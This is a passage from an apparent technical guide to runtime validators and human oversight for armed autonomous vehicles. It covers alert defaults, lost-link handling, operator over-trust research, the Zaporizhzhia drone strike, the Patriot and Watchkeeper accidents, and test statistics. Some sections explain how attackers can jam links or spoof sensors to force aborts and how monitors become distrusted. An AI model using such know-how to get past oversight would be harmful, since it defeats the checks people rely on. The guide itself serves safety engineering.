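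A specification that allows veto should therefore limit the number of vehicles per operator, or require the validator to switch to consent when the queue gets too long. The countdown should start only when the ground station confirms that the alert is on the screen, because otherwise an action under veto will always go ahead when the link is down.

### What the vehicle does without an answer

An alert may go unanswered because the operator is busy or away from the desk, or because the alert or the reply never arrived. If the ground station confirms that it displayed the alert but nobody answers within, for example, 15 seconds, the validator can send the alert to a second person. If no confirmation comes, alerting a second person at the same ground station won't help.

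The vehicle then has four basic options. It can continue with the action, hold it, return home, or abort, which here means ending the mission immediately and landing at the nearest suitable place. The best option depends on the action:

| Option | Making the weapon ready | Turning to avoid another aircraft | Observing area A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The weapon becomes ready without permission | The aircraft turns in time | The aircraft stores its images on board |
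| Hold | The weapon stays safe | The aircraft flies on towards the other one | The camera waits |
| Return | The weapon stays safe, but the patrol ends | The way home may lead towards the other aircraft | Nobody watches the area |
| Abort | The weapon stays safe, and the aircraft lands away from its base | Landing takes too long to prevent a collision | Nobody watches the area |

If the operator does not answer, holding off is the best default for using the weapon but the worst for turning to avoid a collision. Suppose the patrol aircraft is flying at 50 metres per second and a light aircraft 2,000 metres away is approaching head-on at 60 metres per second. They will meet in about 18.2 seconds. At a 30-degree bank, the patrol aircraft needs about 7.5 seconds to move 150 metres to one side, so it must start the turn within about 10.7 seconds, and somewhat sooner to allow time to roll into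 it.

The designer should therefore set a default for each type of action instead of one for the whole vehicle. On the patrol aircraft, an unanswered readiness command lapses, an avoidance turn goes ahead at once, and the camera keeps recording within its permitted area. If the turn would break another rule, such as the requirement to stay inside area A, the validator should follow the ranking of the rules that their owners have approved.

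Returning and aborting also carry risks. The route home may cross an area that air traffic controllers have closed since take-off, and people may be standing at the emergency landing site. A boat that stops its engine may drift into a shipping lane. Testers should examine each default action as carefully as the mission.

### Lost link

When the link is lost, the operator can no longer take part in any decision. In *Overcoming performance anxiety*, Nick Flaherty describes how autopilots let users set automatic responses in advance, including one for lost communications. He also describes checks of engine temperature and fuel at each waypoint, with a fallback that lets the mission continue without a link. Continuing may suit a delivery or survey flight. An armed aircraft can also continue its route, but its weapon needs a stricter default because a commander can no longer withdraw an authorisation.

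The vehicle first has to determine that the link is down. A common method is for the ground station to send a short message at regular intervals, known as a heartbeat. If several in a row fail to arrive, the vehicle treats the link as lost. In this example, the ground station sends one heartbeat a second, each has an independent 1-in-10 chance of getting lost, and returning the weapon to safe takes three seconds:

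| Missed heartbeats before the weapon returns to safe | Needless returns per hour of readiness | Longest time the weapon stays ready after the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 32 | 5 s |
| 3 | About 3 | 6 s |
| 5 | About 0.03 | 8 s |
| No heartbeat check | 0 | 120 s, until the authorisation expires |

Waiting for five missed heartbeats instead of two adds only three seconds and removes nearly all needless returns. In practice, losses come in bursts, such as when a hill blocks the antenna, so needless returns would be more frequent than this suggests. The designer should measure the link on real flights before choosing the number. Even so, eight seconds is much better than relying on the 120-second limit alone.

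The rest of the vehicle can respond more slowly. The patrol aircraft might make its weapon safe after five seconds, fly to an agreed loiter point after 30 seconds, and return to base after ten minutes or when its fuel falls to a set reserve. The operator and air traffic controllers should know this sequence before take-off, so they can predict where the aircraft will be when they can't reach it.

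If the duty officer approved a readiness command just as the link failed, the approval could arrive minutes later, when the link is restored. Each approval should therefore identify the specific command it applies to, and the validator should reject the approval if that command has expired. The aircraft should also report what it did during the outage before it accepts new instructions.

### An attacker who provokes needless aborts

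If every alert or lost link sends the aircraft home, an attacker can end a patrol without taking control of anything. Jamming the radio for a few seconds, or making one sensor report a false position, might be enough. This would leave area A unwatched even though the validator followed its rules.

The best protection is the smallest response that removes the danger. Returning the weapon to safe disrupts the patrol very little, so one sign of trouble should be enough to trigger it. Ending the patrol is much more disruptive, so the validator should first look for confirmation from an independent source. If brief jamming only makes the aircraft fly to its loiter point, the attacker interrupts the patrol for a few minutes and has to keep jamming to end the patrol.

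Satellite navigation is a typical example. Flaherty explains that when the signal disappears, the vehicle must determine whether it has lost the signal or someone is spoofing it. The vehicle compares the satellite position with readings from its internal sensors and stops using the satellite channel if it detects spoofing. It can then continue with the other sensors, whose errors grow over time, and return if its position becomes too uncertain for it to stay within the boundary.

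The validator shouldn't become more lenient on its own after repeated false alarms. If it did, an attacker could trigger harmless alarms until it ignored an important one. A person should review the pattern and authorise any change of threshold, as with any other change to the rules. This arrangement favours keeping the weapon safe, so an attacker can jam the link to keep it safe but not to make it ready. The commander of a lone patrol aircraft can probably accept that, but the commander of a ship that depends on the aircraft for protection may not.

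### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises an investigation of the strike that The New York Times published on 24 August. Operators launched the drone and about five others towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. As the drone approached, its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed them, struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people who were sheltering there.

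The drones carried video cameras but had no antennas for contacting an operator. Ukrainian air defence officials detected no radio traffic from the group, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The drones' computers were unencrypted, so investigators could read the code listing the types of object the software was trained to attack. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* notes that earlier AI-guided drones generally needed a pilot to confirm the target.

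These findings come from Ukrainian officials, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. The missing antennas and the code are strong evidence that nobody could intervene after launch. The conclusion that the drone was aiming at the tanks is less certain, because the drone hit something else.

The drone could not alert its operators on this flight. It also had no receiver, so it could not receive consent, a veto or notice that its orders had been withdrawn, and its operators could not stop it after launch.

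An on-board validator could still have checked the drone's decisions, but it might not have found a violation. The operators sent the drone to a petrol station, and its software was trained to recognise objects found there, so its orders may have allowed it to attack the tanks. In that case, the people who gave the orders were responsible for the danger to civilians near the station. A monitor of the flight path might have detected that the drone was too low to clear the apartment building, but a check of its permissions would not have, because the impact wasn't a targeting decision.

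If the patrol aircraft misses five heartbeats, its operator may be out of reach, and the validator can then make the weapon safe. A drone with no receiver never gets heartbeats, so its designers can't use their absence as a reason to stop.

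## False alarms, missed alarms and over-trust

An operator who receives a clear alert in time can still ignore it, check it too slowly or believe it when it is wrong. Psychologists have studied these responses by giving people simulated drones with imperfect alarms. Many of them use Meyer's 2001 distinction between compliance, which means responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means attending to other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms weaken compliance and missed detections weaken reliance.

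### Experiments with simulated drones

Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two experiments in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. They flew a simulated drone through a series of mission legs while searching for targets and watching for system failures. When the alarms were less reliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of the failures, while missed alarms were associated with worse performance on the other tasks.

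Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eye movements of 39 student pilots on similar missions. Each pilot faced ten system failures, and each of the four groups had a different alarm. These are the results for failures that occurred while the pilots were busy inspecting a target:

| Alarm | Errors | Failures detected | Average response time | Time to first look at the gauges |
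|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s |
| Fully reliable | None | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 1 false alarm, 3 misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4.0 s |

Pilots with either unreliable alarm detected fewer failures than pilots with no alarm at all. Those who had heard false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges and about seven more to respond. The five seconds a designer allows for the operator's decision at minute 42 could therefore be far too short.

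Pilots whose alarm missed failures still looked promptly when it sounded. But they spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges during quieter periods, compared with 5.7% for pilots with the fully reliable alarm. They also found fewer camouflaged targets on the ground (61% versus 82%), although the differences between groups on that task were only marginally significant. Each group had about ten pilots, so these percentages are rough.

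False alarms can weaken reliance too. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 undergraduates a joystick tracking task and a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms and no misses, while another had one that gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The false alarms hurt detection more than the misses did. They also made tracking worse than with a perfect alarm, even when no alarm was sounding, presumably because participants kept checking the gauge.

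The same students still accepted 35% of the false alarms as real failures, even though the researchers had told them what kind of error to expect. Frequent false alarms can therefore slow an operator's response to real alerts without preventing the operator from believing some false ones.

Other evidence favours accepting more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that an alarm with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on a second task, and concludes that misses are harmful. The right balance probably depends on how easily the operator can check an alert and how much harm a miss would do. For the patrol aircraft, a false alarm about readiness delays a permitted command, while a miss lets the weapon become ready without permission.

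### How unreliable an alarm can be before it stops helping

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 16 studies to estimate the reliability below which an automated aid does more harm than good. They put it at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Designers could easily mistake this figure for a general standard.

In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis for the FAA. They excluded studies without a proper comparison, added three others and measured the size of each effect instead of counting significant results. The 12 studies they analyzed gave a break-even point of 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two studies showed any harm from automation, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a break-even point.

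In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two more reliable aids helped people tell signals from noise. They also cite studies in which people with an aid performed well below the best level its information allowed, so an operator can still make mistakes even when the validator is accurate.

"Reliability" in these analyses means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alert. Almost all of a validator's cases call for no alert, so its reliability can be extremely high even if most of the alerts it gives are false.

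### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose one decision in 10,000 is inappropriate. The validator catches 99% of inappropriate decisions and raises an alert for 0.1% of permitted ones. Out of a million decisions, the results are:

| Decision | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Permitted | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alerts, about 9%, are real. If the mission autonomy makes 10,000 decisions in a shift, the operator sees about ten false alerts and one real one. Yet the validator judges 99.9% of decisions correctly, far above either break-even point.

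Positive predictive value is the proportion of alerts that are real. Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between this value and how much an aid helped, so their analysis can't provide a minimum value for validators. They had a similar problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, which passed the 65% mark when they counted every time it was correctly silent but failed when they counted none of those times.

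Here is how the proportion of real alerts responds to a change in one number at a time:

| Change | Proportion of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0% |
| Catch every inappropriate decision | 9.1% |
| Cut false alarms tenfold, to 0.01% of permitted decisions | 50% |
| One decision in 100 is inappropriate, perhaps during an attack | 91% |

Improving detection barely changes the share of alerts that are real, while cutting false alarms raises it a great deal. But if the designer cuts false alarms by narrowing the warning margin, the validator may miss more violations. If the narrower margin lowers detection from 99% to 90%, about 47% of alerts are real, but the validator misses ten violations in a million decisions instead of one. Better data, such as a more accurate position or an authorisation record that updates faster, can reduce both kinds of error.

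The last row shows how experience can mislead an operator. After months in which nine out of ten alerts were false, the operator may dismiss an alert during an attack, when nine out of ten are real. A sudden rise in alerts is therefore a reason to check them more carefully, even though it may look like a malfunction.

These rates also differ between rules. A boundary alarm relies on a predicted flight path and will often be wrong. A missing-authorisation alarm relies only on a record and a clock, so it should raise far fewer false alarms if the record is up to date. Reporting one combined rate could make operators distrust the authorisation alarm because of the boundary alarm's errors.

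### Suspecting a cyber-attack

Nobody was trying to hide the failures in the drone experiments, but an attacker may try to make everything look normal, so the operator also has to consider whether the vehicle's data is false. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, using an uncrewed ground vehicle and a "sentinel", a program that alerts the operator to cyber-attacks. They put 32 air force officers through eight mission scenarios.

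When the sentinel failed to give an alert, the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions also varied widely. The researchers classed 17.2% of responses as less desirable and 21.9% as over-reliance on the system. When the sentinel gave a false alert, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable. (These percentages fit 11, 14 and 61 out of 64 responses, or two per officer for each type of error.)

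False alerts did much less harm here than in the student experiments. The officers may have had more time to check them, and they hadn't heard dozens of false alarms beforehand. Missed alerts are the greater concern for a validator, because in more than a fifth of responses, officers relied on a system that had failed to warn them.

Officers who were more suspicious made less desirable decisions, and made them more slowly. A confusing scenario could easily produce both the suspicion and the poor decisions, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. An alert alone did not raise suspicion, but an alert combined with an actual attack did. *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* describes an alert as a catalyst for a wider search for information, which may then lead to suspicion.

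That search only helps if the operator has a source of information the attacker doesn't control. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) proposes having the operator work out a drone's location visually to help detect false GPS signals. On the patrol aircraft, the operator could compare the coastline in the camera image with the map, but over open sea there would be nothing to compare.

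### Students, professionals and military crews

Many participants in these experiments were students, and professionals sometimes did better. In one study that Rein and colleagues analysed, certified air traffic controllers performed about as well with a 67%-reliable aid as without it, and moderately better with a 75%-reliable one. Their expertise may explain this, but they were also doing a different job from the students who flew simulated drones.

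Failures were also much more common in the laboratory than inappropriate decisions are likely to be on a mission. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study encountered a failure in half the trials. A military operator may wait weeks for a real alert and respond more slowly when it comes. But military crews have longer training, written procedures and colleagues who can notice a mistake.

Wohleber (2019) notes in *Vigilance and Automation* that people in traditional vigilance research watch for one kind of signal, while someone supervising several drones switches between tasks with help from automation. Wohleber therefore used a multi-drone simulation with 131 participants to study the effects of time on task and automation reliability.

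Operators also have to judge a validator's reliability from the errors they notice. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how well people make such estimates as their experience and the visibility of the errors change. Visibility matters because operators can recognize a false alert by checking it but may never discover a missed violation.

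The finding that false alarms slow people down probably applies to military crews, since they too have limited attention. The percentages and response times do not transfer directly, so a buyer should measure them with the crews who will use the validator, working on their normal tasks.

### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish two ways people can fail when a system that has worked well makes its first error. Automation bias means following wrong advice, as when an officer authorises readiness because the software labels a fishing boat "hostile". Complacency means failing to notice a problem because the system gave no advice, as when an operator doesn't look at the boat because no alert has sounded.

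Two shootdowns in the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that a wrong classification can be fatal. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the aircraft did not answer an electronic identification query. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after mistaking the jet for a ballistic missile.

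The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground throughout the war, so any aircraft the crew saw was almost certainly friendly. But the display showed the Tornado as a missile, and if that was right, waiting for more evidence would have put the battery at risk.

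Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that requiring a person to authorise each engagement creates a natural fail-safe, because the person can stop a failing weapon before it does more damage. The Tornado's loss shows a limit to this argument, because a person was involved in the decision to fire and the classification still went uncorrected. Human approval works as a check only if the person has other evidence and enough time to use it. A validator with its own record of friendly flights and return routes might have given the Patriot crew a reason to doubt the classification within the minute they had.

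### The Watchkeeper accident

Operators can also cause an accident by overriding automation that is working correctly. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a study by Lynch, Banks and colleagues led by the University of Southampton, analyses the loss of a Watchkeeper surveillance drone at West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018. The drone was landing automatically in a crosswind. It touched the runway, but its landing system did not sense the contact, so the system aborted the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The crew cut the engine because they thought the drone had landed on the grass.

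| Stage | What the crew expected | What they saw or heard | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | A crosswind landing, with no deliberate aborts | The drone pointed left but followed the centreline | Read out the landing stages and turned the camera backwards to protect it |
| Touchdown | Some drift, which was common at this airport | Controllers reported a touchdown, and the video showed drift | Called the drift "left", then corrected it to "right" |
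| After the automatic abort | A drone on the grass, slowing quickly | The video showed grass that appeared still | Ordered an abort, then cut the engine |

The drone fell from 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree. The crew had made their decision within about six seconds. (Lynch and colleagues mostly put the manual abort four seconds after the automatic one, though one passage says two. The engine cut followed two seconds after the manual abort.)

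Another screen showed an alert about the automatic abort, along with the drone's height and rate of climb. The alert was hard to notice, and the crew were watching the video. Lynch and colleagues suggest making the alert more prominent, adding a sound and training crews in when to use the video feed. They add that it may be necessary to switch the feed off during landing, since the camera was designed for surveillance, not for landing.

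The researchers worked from the official accident report with four specialists, so their account of what the crew were thinking is partly a reconstruction. But it explains why sensible people made this mistake. The touchdown report, the drift and the picture of grass all fitted a landing, and the crew knew that a Watchkeeper slows faster on grass than on a runway.

A good validator alert shows the weapon's measured state. A similar line beside the engine-cut button, such as "CLIMBING, 40 FT", might have prevented the accident.

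### Remedies

A graded alert uses a stronger signal when the evidence of a violation is stronger. Suppose the validator divides the earlier 1,099 alerts into a strong group with 90 real and 100 false ones, and a weak group with 9 real and 900 false ones. About 47% of the strong alerts are real, compared with about 1% of the weak ones. The operator can respond quickly to the strong group but will probably learn to ignore the weak one, including its nine real violations. The validator should therefore hold the command for both groups and use the grade only to decide how urgently to interrupt the operator. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* leaves the benefits of graded alerts to further research.

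Stating the validator's confidence gives the operator more information, but people often use it badly. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a sensitivity of *d*′ = 3, which would mean about 93% correct answers if it made both kinds of error equally often. Even so, people working with it did little better than the least efficient models predicted. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

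Telling people how often alarms are right has a small benefit. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found that participants with this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those without it. Schuler's analysis of earlier experiments also found that people checked the evidence more often when the automation was less reliable. But checking takes time, and in one of Schuler's experiments, participants accepted lower accuracy in detecting threats to give more attention to a tracking task.

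Explanations can increase over-trust. In a study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), people used an AI aid to classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions, and they were more likely to accept its answer, right or wrong, when it came with an explanation. Vehicle operators might respond differently, but the result is another reason for an alert to show evidence before any argument for a particular decision.

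The case for training with planted violations is mostly indirect. Alshammari (2019), in *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security*, recommends training operators to detect cyber-attacks on uncrewed systems, but a recommendation is not evidence that a particular exercise works. Schuler found that people adjusted to an alarm through feedback after each trial. Operators seldom get this feedback on a mission, but planted violations could provide it.

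Planted violations also raise the share of alerts worth acting on. In the shift with one real alert and ten false ones, adding nine planted violations makes about half of the 20 alerts worth acting on. But an operator may mistake a real violation for another exercise. Trainers should run these exercises in a simulator or on recorded missions, tell operators the correct answer immediately, and never send a planted command to a real weapon.

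Reducing the number of vehicles per operator gives the operator more time for each alert, but it doesn't change the proportion of alerts that are real, because it removes real and false ones equally. The 2005 experiment by Wickens and colleagues suggests that the extra time could help a great deal. When the student pilots weren't busy inspecting a target, every group detected every failure, even with the unreliable alarms. Each pilot flew only one drone, so the experiment tested workload and not the number of vehicles. An operator with several aircraft could get some of the same benefit if the ground station delayed routine requests while a held weapon command was waiting for an answer.

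## Testing the validator and approving it for use

Testers should start by checking the rules on paper, where mistakes are easiest to fix, and finish with real flights. In *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, D'Amico and Young (2018) describe a similar progression at Johns Hopkins APL, from fully simulated missions to simulations with human players and then to real hardware and controlled outdoor tests. They draw on more than 35 demonstrations over 15 years but don't compare this order with any other.

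### Five tests, from paper to flight

| Test | A pass shows | A pass can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Check the rules for contradictions | The vehicle can obey all the rules at once | The rules match the commander's intentions |
| Replay recorded missions | How often the validator interrupts normal flights | How often it misses violations, because recordings contain few |
| Inject faults and unauthorised commands in simulation | The validator handles the problems the testers thought of | Real equipment behaves like the simulation |
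| Test with hardware and real operators | Holds and alerts arrive in time | Operators will respond as well after weeks without an alert |
| Fly with a safety crew | The system works with real sensors, radios and weather | The miss rate, because there are too few flights |

Rules that look sensible separately can contradict each other. Suppose one rule lets the patrol aircraft's weapon become ready only in the engagement stance, and another lets the aircraft enter that stance only when its weapon is ready. With both rules in force, the weapon can never become ready. A search for conflicting rules should also look for deadlocks like this one. To check that the validator matches the commander's intentions, testers can describe 20 situations, ask the commander which actions the validator should hold, and compare the answers with what the validator does.

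In a replay, testers feed recorded data to the validator as if the flight were happening now. If 400 hours of recordings produce eight alerts, and reviewers find that all eight were for permitted actions, the false-alarm rate is one per 50 flight hours. Once the validator holds a command, the rest of the recording is no longer realistic, because the command went through in the recorded flight.

In simulation, testers can send commands that the validator should hold, such as one whose authorisation is for a different area or one from an officer whose watch has ended. They can also set the validator's clock wrong, cut its connection to the authorisation record, or restart it while it is checking a command. They also need to send authorised commands, so that a validator that holds everything fails the test.

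Cases close to a limit often expose gaps in the specification. For example, an authorisation that is 118 seconds old is still valid when the readiness command arrives, but it will expire during the four seconds the weapon takes to become ready. The validator should hold this command, but a rule that checks the authorisation's age only when the command arrives would let it through.

For the fourth test, the validator runs on its final hardware, connected to a dummy weapon that only reports its state. Operators do their normal work without being told when a violation is coming. Testers should also compare different versions of an alert. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy of robots. People worked with it most efficiently when it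 gave a reason, such as dense fog. When it also reported the age of its information, people became overloaded and too trusting. The alert for minute 42 includes the time when the validator read the record, so testers should check whether that detail helps.

Flight tests need a safety crew, but the crew may not react in time. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver on board. Video suggested that the driver was distracted, and Sparrow and colleagues say the accident can be seen as a failure of test planning because the plan relied on unrealistic expectations of the driver. A safety pilot should therefore have short shifts, regular tasks and a way to stop the aircraft that doesn't depend on the validator. If the pilot steps in before the validator acts, testers should record no result for that trial, since nobody knows what the validator would have done.

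### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what a buyer needs to know:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections | Inappropriate actions without an alert, divided by all inappropriate actions in the test | A test full of easy cases gives a low rate |
| False alarms per flight hour | Alerts about permitted actions, divided by hours flown | Long, uneventful transits lower the rate |
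| Time from command to alert | From the autonomy issuing the command to the alert appearing on the operator's screen | An average hides rare long delays |
| Time to operator response | From the alert appearing to the operator entering a decision | Operators respond faster when they expect a test |
| Harm prevented by the whole system | Harmful outcomes with the validator off, minus those with it on, in the same scenarios | It can leave out harm that the validator causes |

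Testers should also time how long the validator takes to hold a command. Suppose it holds 98 commands in 0.3 seconds each and two in six seconds each. The average is about 0.4 seconds, well within the four seconds the weapon takes to become ready, but the weapon would still become ready without permission after the two slower commands.

A validator can detect almost every violation but prevent fewer of them. Suppose testers run 1,000 simulated missions, each with one unauthorised readiness command, and the weapon becomes ready every time when the validator is off. With the validator on, it misses five commands. It detects the other 995 and alerts the operator, but it holds 15 of them too late to stop the weapon from becoming ready. The miss rate is 0.5%, but the weapon becomes ready in 20 missions, or 2%.

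The testers should then run 1,000 missions with authorised commands. If the validator wrongly holds commands in 30 of these missions, and the aircraft is protecting a ship in some of them, people could die because of the delays. The commander has to weigh this harm against the 980 unauthorised changes of state that the validator prevented, and combining the two into one score would hide that choice.

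### How many trials are enough

If a validator misses a fraction *p* of violations, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 1% miss rate and 300 trials, this is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. So if testers see no misses in 300 trials, they can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1%.

The upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. The same shortcut works for flight hours: after 400 hours without a false alarm, the upper limit is about 0.75 per 100 hours, provided that false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate. Testers can allow for a few misses if they plan a longer test:

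| Misses allowed | Trials needed for a 1% limit | Trials needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

Testers must choose a row before they start. If they keep adding trials after each miss until the result looks acceptable, they can no longer claim 95% confidence. If engineers fix a fault and repeat the same 300 trials, a clean result shows only that the fix works in those cases, so testers have to start the count again with new trials.

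The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten scenarios, each repeated 30 times. A rule-based validator gives the same answer for the same inputs, so the testers have only ten independent results. With no misses in ten trials, the upper limit is about 26%.

Changing the wind or the aircraft's position between repeats helps, but usually not enough to make the results independent. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *r* is only 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the upper limit is 3.8%. Using 30 aircraft doesn't solve the problem either. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with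 the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time.

The trials must also resemble real missions. Suppose the validator misses every violation that occurs while it is loading new rules, and one trial in 1,000 falls during such an update. There is a 74% chance that 300 trials will include no such case. If headquarters updates the rules so often during a real operation that one violation in 50 falls during an update, the validator will miss at least 2% of violations.

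Sparrow and colleagues think this problem rules out ordinary statistical sampling for complex autonomy, because nobody knows how often each situation will arise. They see no new difficulty in testing systems that make decisions by comparing a few inputs with simple thresholds. The readiness rule is one of these, with five yes-or-no conditions about the authorisation (action, area, person, age and no withdrawal) and two about the aircraft (position and stance). Testers can try all 128 combinations, and the validator should allow readiness in only one.

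The random trials can then concentrate on faults outside the rule, such as lost messages, overloaded processors and inaccurate clocks. If the validator also relies on image recognition, its inputs are far too varied to list.

### Finding the cause of a wrong decision

In a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers can't judge a complex autonomous system only by watching what it does. Testers also need to record its internal steps, which the researchers divide into perception (what is there), reasoning (what it means) and selection (what to do about it). Each step needs an output that people can compare with the facts.

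Suppose the patrol aircraft commands readiness because of a harmless fishing boat. The log could point to several different causes:

| What the log shows | Where the decision went wrong |
|---|---|
| The software labelled the boat a warship | Perception |
| It recognised a fishing boat but predicted an attack | Reasoning |
| It judged the boat harmless and commanded readiness anyway | Selection |
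| Every entry is correct, but there is no field for withdrawn authorisations | An incomplete model of the world |

The engineers would have to fix something different in each case. In the last one, retraining the image software would waste time. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that translating a machine's internal data into something people can check is often difficult, because the machine may not represent the world as people do.

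They also ask whether a problem can be fixed, involves a trade-off, or is one users must accept. In their example, a Doppler radar should easily detect fast vehicles, so if it misses them, engineers should be able to fix the fault. Lowering the detection threshold finds more slow vehicles but also causes more false alarms. A stationary vehicle may be indistinguishable from its background, in which case no adjustment will help. These distinctions help in deciding whether to send a validator back to its developer or change the way crews use it.

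The evidence for the method is limited. Sparrow and colleagues reason from accidents and earlier research, and they don't report a trial showing that testers who use the method find more faults. They wrote before investigators had finished examining the Uber crash, so they offered its possible causes only as illustrations.

### "Safe to operate itself safely"

*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues) examines how Britain's Royal Navy could approve autonomous systems. The navy now checks that equipment is safe to operate and that its people operate it safely, just as a driver on civilian roads needs an inspection certificate for the car and a driving licence.

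An autonomous vehicle doesn't fit this division because it takes over part of the driver's job. The authorities that certify equipment can't assess learned decisions with their usual methods, and those that train sailors don't know how to check a machine's training data. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third status, "safe to operate itself safely".

A system would first receive interim accreditation for a particular environment. After extensive use in which it consistently behaved as expected, it could earn full accreditation, which the authorities could withdraw at any time. Staff would monitor the system throughout and use the results to update its requirements and risk assessment.

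The paper doesn't specify how much use is enough. Suppose the navy wants 95% confidence that violations occur less than once in 1,000 flight hours. It would then need about 3,000 hours without a violation, which would take six years at 500 hours a year. A major software update during that time could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

A validator can record every command it holds back, which gives the authorities a count of the violations the autonomous system attempted. This count excludes violations the validator misses, but staff can estimate their number by adding unauthorised commands to recordings of recent missions and replaying them on a separate copy of the validator.

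Spayne and colleagues also want buyers to ask, early in development, which parts of a system need to be autonomous at all. They don't think it is viable yet to buy autonomous systems as the norm. On the patrol aircraft, a designer could let the autonomy plan routes but give it no way to command readiness, so that only a person could do so.

Their proposal rests on a literature review and 20 interviews with people in defence and industry. Most interviewees confused automated systems with autonomous ones, which is a good reason to define terms in a contract but isn't evidence that the new status would prevent accidents. They describe their model as hypothetical and were still validating it through interviews when they published the paper.

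### What approval requires in the United States

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, the US rules on autonomous weapons, by 3 September and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. A programme office should check the Pentagon's directives website for a newer edition before relying on the January 2023 text.

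That directive requires realistic testing for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including tests against an adversary who adapts. After a software change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive also requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force and displays that give operators clear feedback on the system's status.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend ships and bases, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The patrol aircraft would still need the tests but probably not this review, since it counts as semi-autonomous because a person selects each target. Just Security recommends that the update tighten the definitions, because people often use these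 terms interchangeably and a wrong label could let a weapon avoid the review.

Before use, the senior officials must confirm that someone is monitoring changes in the weapon's environment, data and use. This monitoring can reveal, for example, that a vehicle tested in the desert now operates over a city, but the rule doesn't require a check on each decision during a mission. The White House memorandum comes somewhat closer by requiring military AI to be "controllable", meaning people can monitor what a system does and correct it. But a supplier could try to meet that requirement with software inside the mission autonomy, so neither document requires a separate validator.

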